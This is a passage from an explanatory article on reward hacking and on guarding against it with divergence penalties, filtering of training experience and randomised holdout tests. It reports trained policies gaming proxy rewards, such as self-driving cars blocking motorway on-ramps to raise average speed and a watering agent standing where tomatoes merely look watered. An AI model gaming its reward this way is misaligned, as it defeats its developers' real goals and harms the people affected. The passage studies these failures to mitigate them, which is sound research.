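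r × g − √(1 − r²) × √(χ² − g²)

With a divergence of 1, this guarantees a gain of 0.8 in the example instead of 0.5. For a positive proxy gain, the two bounds rise above zero at the same divergence, so the newer one guarantees larger improvements but doesn't show that any additional policies are safe.

### Experiments with the penalty

Laidlaw and colleagues tested several versions of the penalty in five simulated tasks. In the traffic task, a few self-driving cars help regulate a larger number of human drivers. The true goal is short journeys, and the proxy is average speed. Without a penalty, the self-driving cars learned to block the motorway's on-ramps. Traffic on the motorway moved faster, but the cars on the ramps waited indefinitely.

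The table shows true scores, and higher is better. The traffic and insulin scores are in thousands.

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | No penalty | Base policy | Best penalty | Trained on the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic control | Rewards average speed | −57.4 | −2.3 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic restrictions | Ignores political costs | −29.6 | −12.3 | −10.2 | −2.65 |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of insulin first | −599 | −72.6 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
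| Chat assistant | Uses a smaller, less reliable reward model | 9.2 | 16.4 | 16.9 | Not tested |
| Watering tomatoes | Rewards standing where all the tomatoes look watered | 2.4 | 5.9 | 9.2 | 8.5 |

In every task, optimising the proxy alone did worse than the base policy, and optimising it with the best penalty did better. The best penalty was the type and strength that gave the highest true score. A developer who can't observe the true reward would have to choose a penalty without knowing that score, and might choose badly.

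What the penalty measures also matters. Developers of chat assistants usually penalise differences between the actions of the old and new policies. In the insulin task, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time took much the same actions as the base policy but pushed patients' glucose far outside the healthy range. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that penalising differences in actions alone can't, in general, guarantee an improvement. They prefer a penalty that also covers differences in the situations that result. The two penalties are the same for an assistant that answers a single message, because its answer doesn't affect which message it receives.

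A penalty can also block good changes. Laidlaw and colleagues construct cases where a better policy exists but the guaranteed gain never rises above zero. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, looked for this problem in four simple simulated worlds. In each of ten training runs, they checked whether any penalty strength would rank a policy trained on the true reward above both a cautious policy and one that exploited the proxy. In one world, no strength worked in any run. In the most favourable world, some strength worked in 40% to 100% of runs, depending on how they set up the comparison.

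Opryshko and colleagues propose checking each new experience before the system learns from it. Their method predicts how the system would behave with and without learning from the experience, and discards the experience if the system's current estimates rate the resulting behaviour as worse. This prevented reward hacking in all seven tasks they tried, but it needs initial data without any hacking. It also fails if the current estimates already assign value to the wrong thing, such as product views in a customer model.

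### Why confounded records break the guarantee

Laidlaw's theorem applies only to actions that the base policy has already tried in the same situations. For any other action, the correlation gives no information about the true reward, which Liu and colleagues point out could be arbitrarily bad. In the marketing example, past customers chose to view the product. Requiring customers to view it would be a new action, so the theorem guarantees nothing about it.

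Suppose that the company overlooks this and treats compulsory views like voluntary ones. It uses the forecast of each customer's value as the proxy, which is $340 for viewers and $140 for everyone else. The standard deviation of the forecast is $80, so the predicted gain of $160 is two standard deviations. The correlation between forecast and actual value is 0.5, and raising the share of viewers from 20% to 100% gives a divergence of 4. The company then calculates:

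(2 − √(0.75 × 4)) / 0.5 = 0.54 standard deviations

The step loses money, even though it appears to guarantee a gain of about $86 per customer because actual value has a standard deviation of $160.

The calculation is wrong because it treats enthusiasts and casual customers as if they were in the same situation. Most of the new views would come from casual customers, who rarely viewed the product before. Counting the two types separately raises the divergence to 7.3, and the guarantee no longer holds. But the company can't count them separately because it has no record of who is an enthusiast.

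Confounding can also inflate the predicted gain in a proxy, such as spending in the first month. The company could measure the real gain by assigning the step at random, but if it can run that experiment long enough, it can also directly measure the outcome it cares about.

### A random tenth of customers

Suppose that the company gives the new policy to a random tenth of customers and keeps the base policy for the rest. The mixture spends its time as follows:

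μ_mix = 0.9μ_b + 0.1μ_π

Its average proxy reward differs from that of the base policy by a tenth as much as before. Its divergence is:

χ²_mix = Σ [0.1(μ_π − μ_b)]² / μ_b = 0.01χ²

The theorem uses the square root of the divergence, so the penalty term also shrinks to a tenth. In the example with a divergence of 4, the bound changes from −0.25 to −0.025. The actual effect on the true reward, averaged over all customers, shrinks to a tenth too.

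The cap therefore reduces the total harm but doesn't turn it into a benefit. The new policy is just as bad for each customer who receives it. This is easy to miss because the divergence falls from 4 to 0.04, which looks very safe, but the proxy gain falls too. Unlike a penalty, which can change the policy the system learns, a cap only limits how many customers receive it. The calculation assumes that each customer stays with one policy and that customers don't affect one another.

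### The cost of waiting

A cap is expensive if the action works. If the agent's forecast were right, limiting the step to 10,000 of the 100,000 newcomers would cost the company $160 for each of the other 90,000, or $14.4 million. If the step instead loses $4 per newcomer, the cap saves only $360,000. So if the forecast had even a 3% chance of being right, a company that had to keep the cap for all 100,000 newcomers would do better on average without it.

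However, the company doesn't need to wait that long, because a gain of $160 would show up in a small test, at least once the company could observe spending. Smaller effects take longer to detect, but delay also costs less when there is less to gain. Feit and Berman use this trade-off to choose the size of a test that maximises total profit:

n = √[ (N/4)(s/σ)² + (¾(s/σ)²)² ] − ¾(s/σ)²

N is the total number of customers, and σ is how much average profit per customer usually varies from one version to another. The formula assumes that the company doesn't expect either version to do better. After the test, the company gives the remaining customers whichever version did better, even if the difference is not statistically significant. With 100,000 newcomers, a standard deviation of $160 and σ = $10, the best test has about 2,300 people per group. If the compulsory step loses $4 per newcomer,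 this test would choose it about one time in five, but the mistake would be fairly cheap.

Feit and Berman also studied 30 experiments in which a retailer withheld its catalogue from some customers. After accounting for printing and postage costs, they expected 23.2% of such campaigns to reduce profit. For a new campaign with 100,000 customers, they recommend first sending the catalogue to 1,884 people and withholding it from 588. A conventional test would send it to 15,996 and withhold it from 7,822. The holdout can be small partly because earlier experiments give the retailer good reason to expect the catalogue to increase sales. An agent's forecast from confounded records would not justify a small holdout in the same way.

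### Withholding something that may help

*Inefficiencies in Digital Advertising Markets* (2019) notes that people in a holdout don't see the advertisement. A shop may lose a sale as a result, but in a hospital or school someone may miss out on help. This objection to holdouts is weaker when nobody knows whether the action helps. The South American phone company, for example, would have kept more customers by calling nobody.

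The objection to withholding a treatment from some people is stronger once an experiment has shown a benefit, and a permanent holdout continues beyond that point. An organisation can end the holdout or regularly replace the people in it, but it then learns less about long-term effects. If a programme has more eligible people than places, a lottery is easier to defend because some people would miss out anyway.

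### Customers who affect one another

A holdout can also give the wrong answer when one customer's treatment affects another. Suppose a shop has 1,000 units of a popular product and always sells out. It promotes the product to a random 1,000 of its 10,000 customers, who buy 190 units, while the other 9,000 buy the remaining 810. The promotion seems to raise the share of customers who buy from 9% to 19%, but total sales are unchanged because the promoted customers bought units that others would have bought.

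The error can also make a campaign look less effective than it is. In the television company's retention experiment, calling a customer's friends made the customer less likely to leave. If the company calls the friends of people in the holdout, those people may stay as well.

Companies can reduce both problems by assigning whole groups of connected customers or, like eBay, entire regions, at the cost of fewer independent comparisons.
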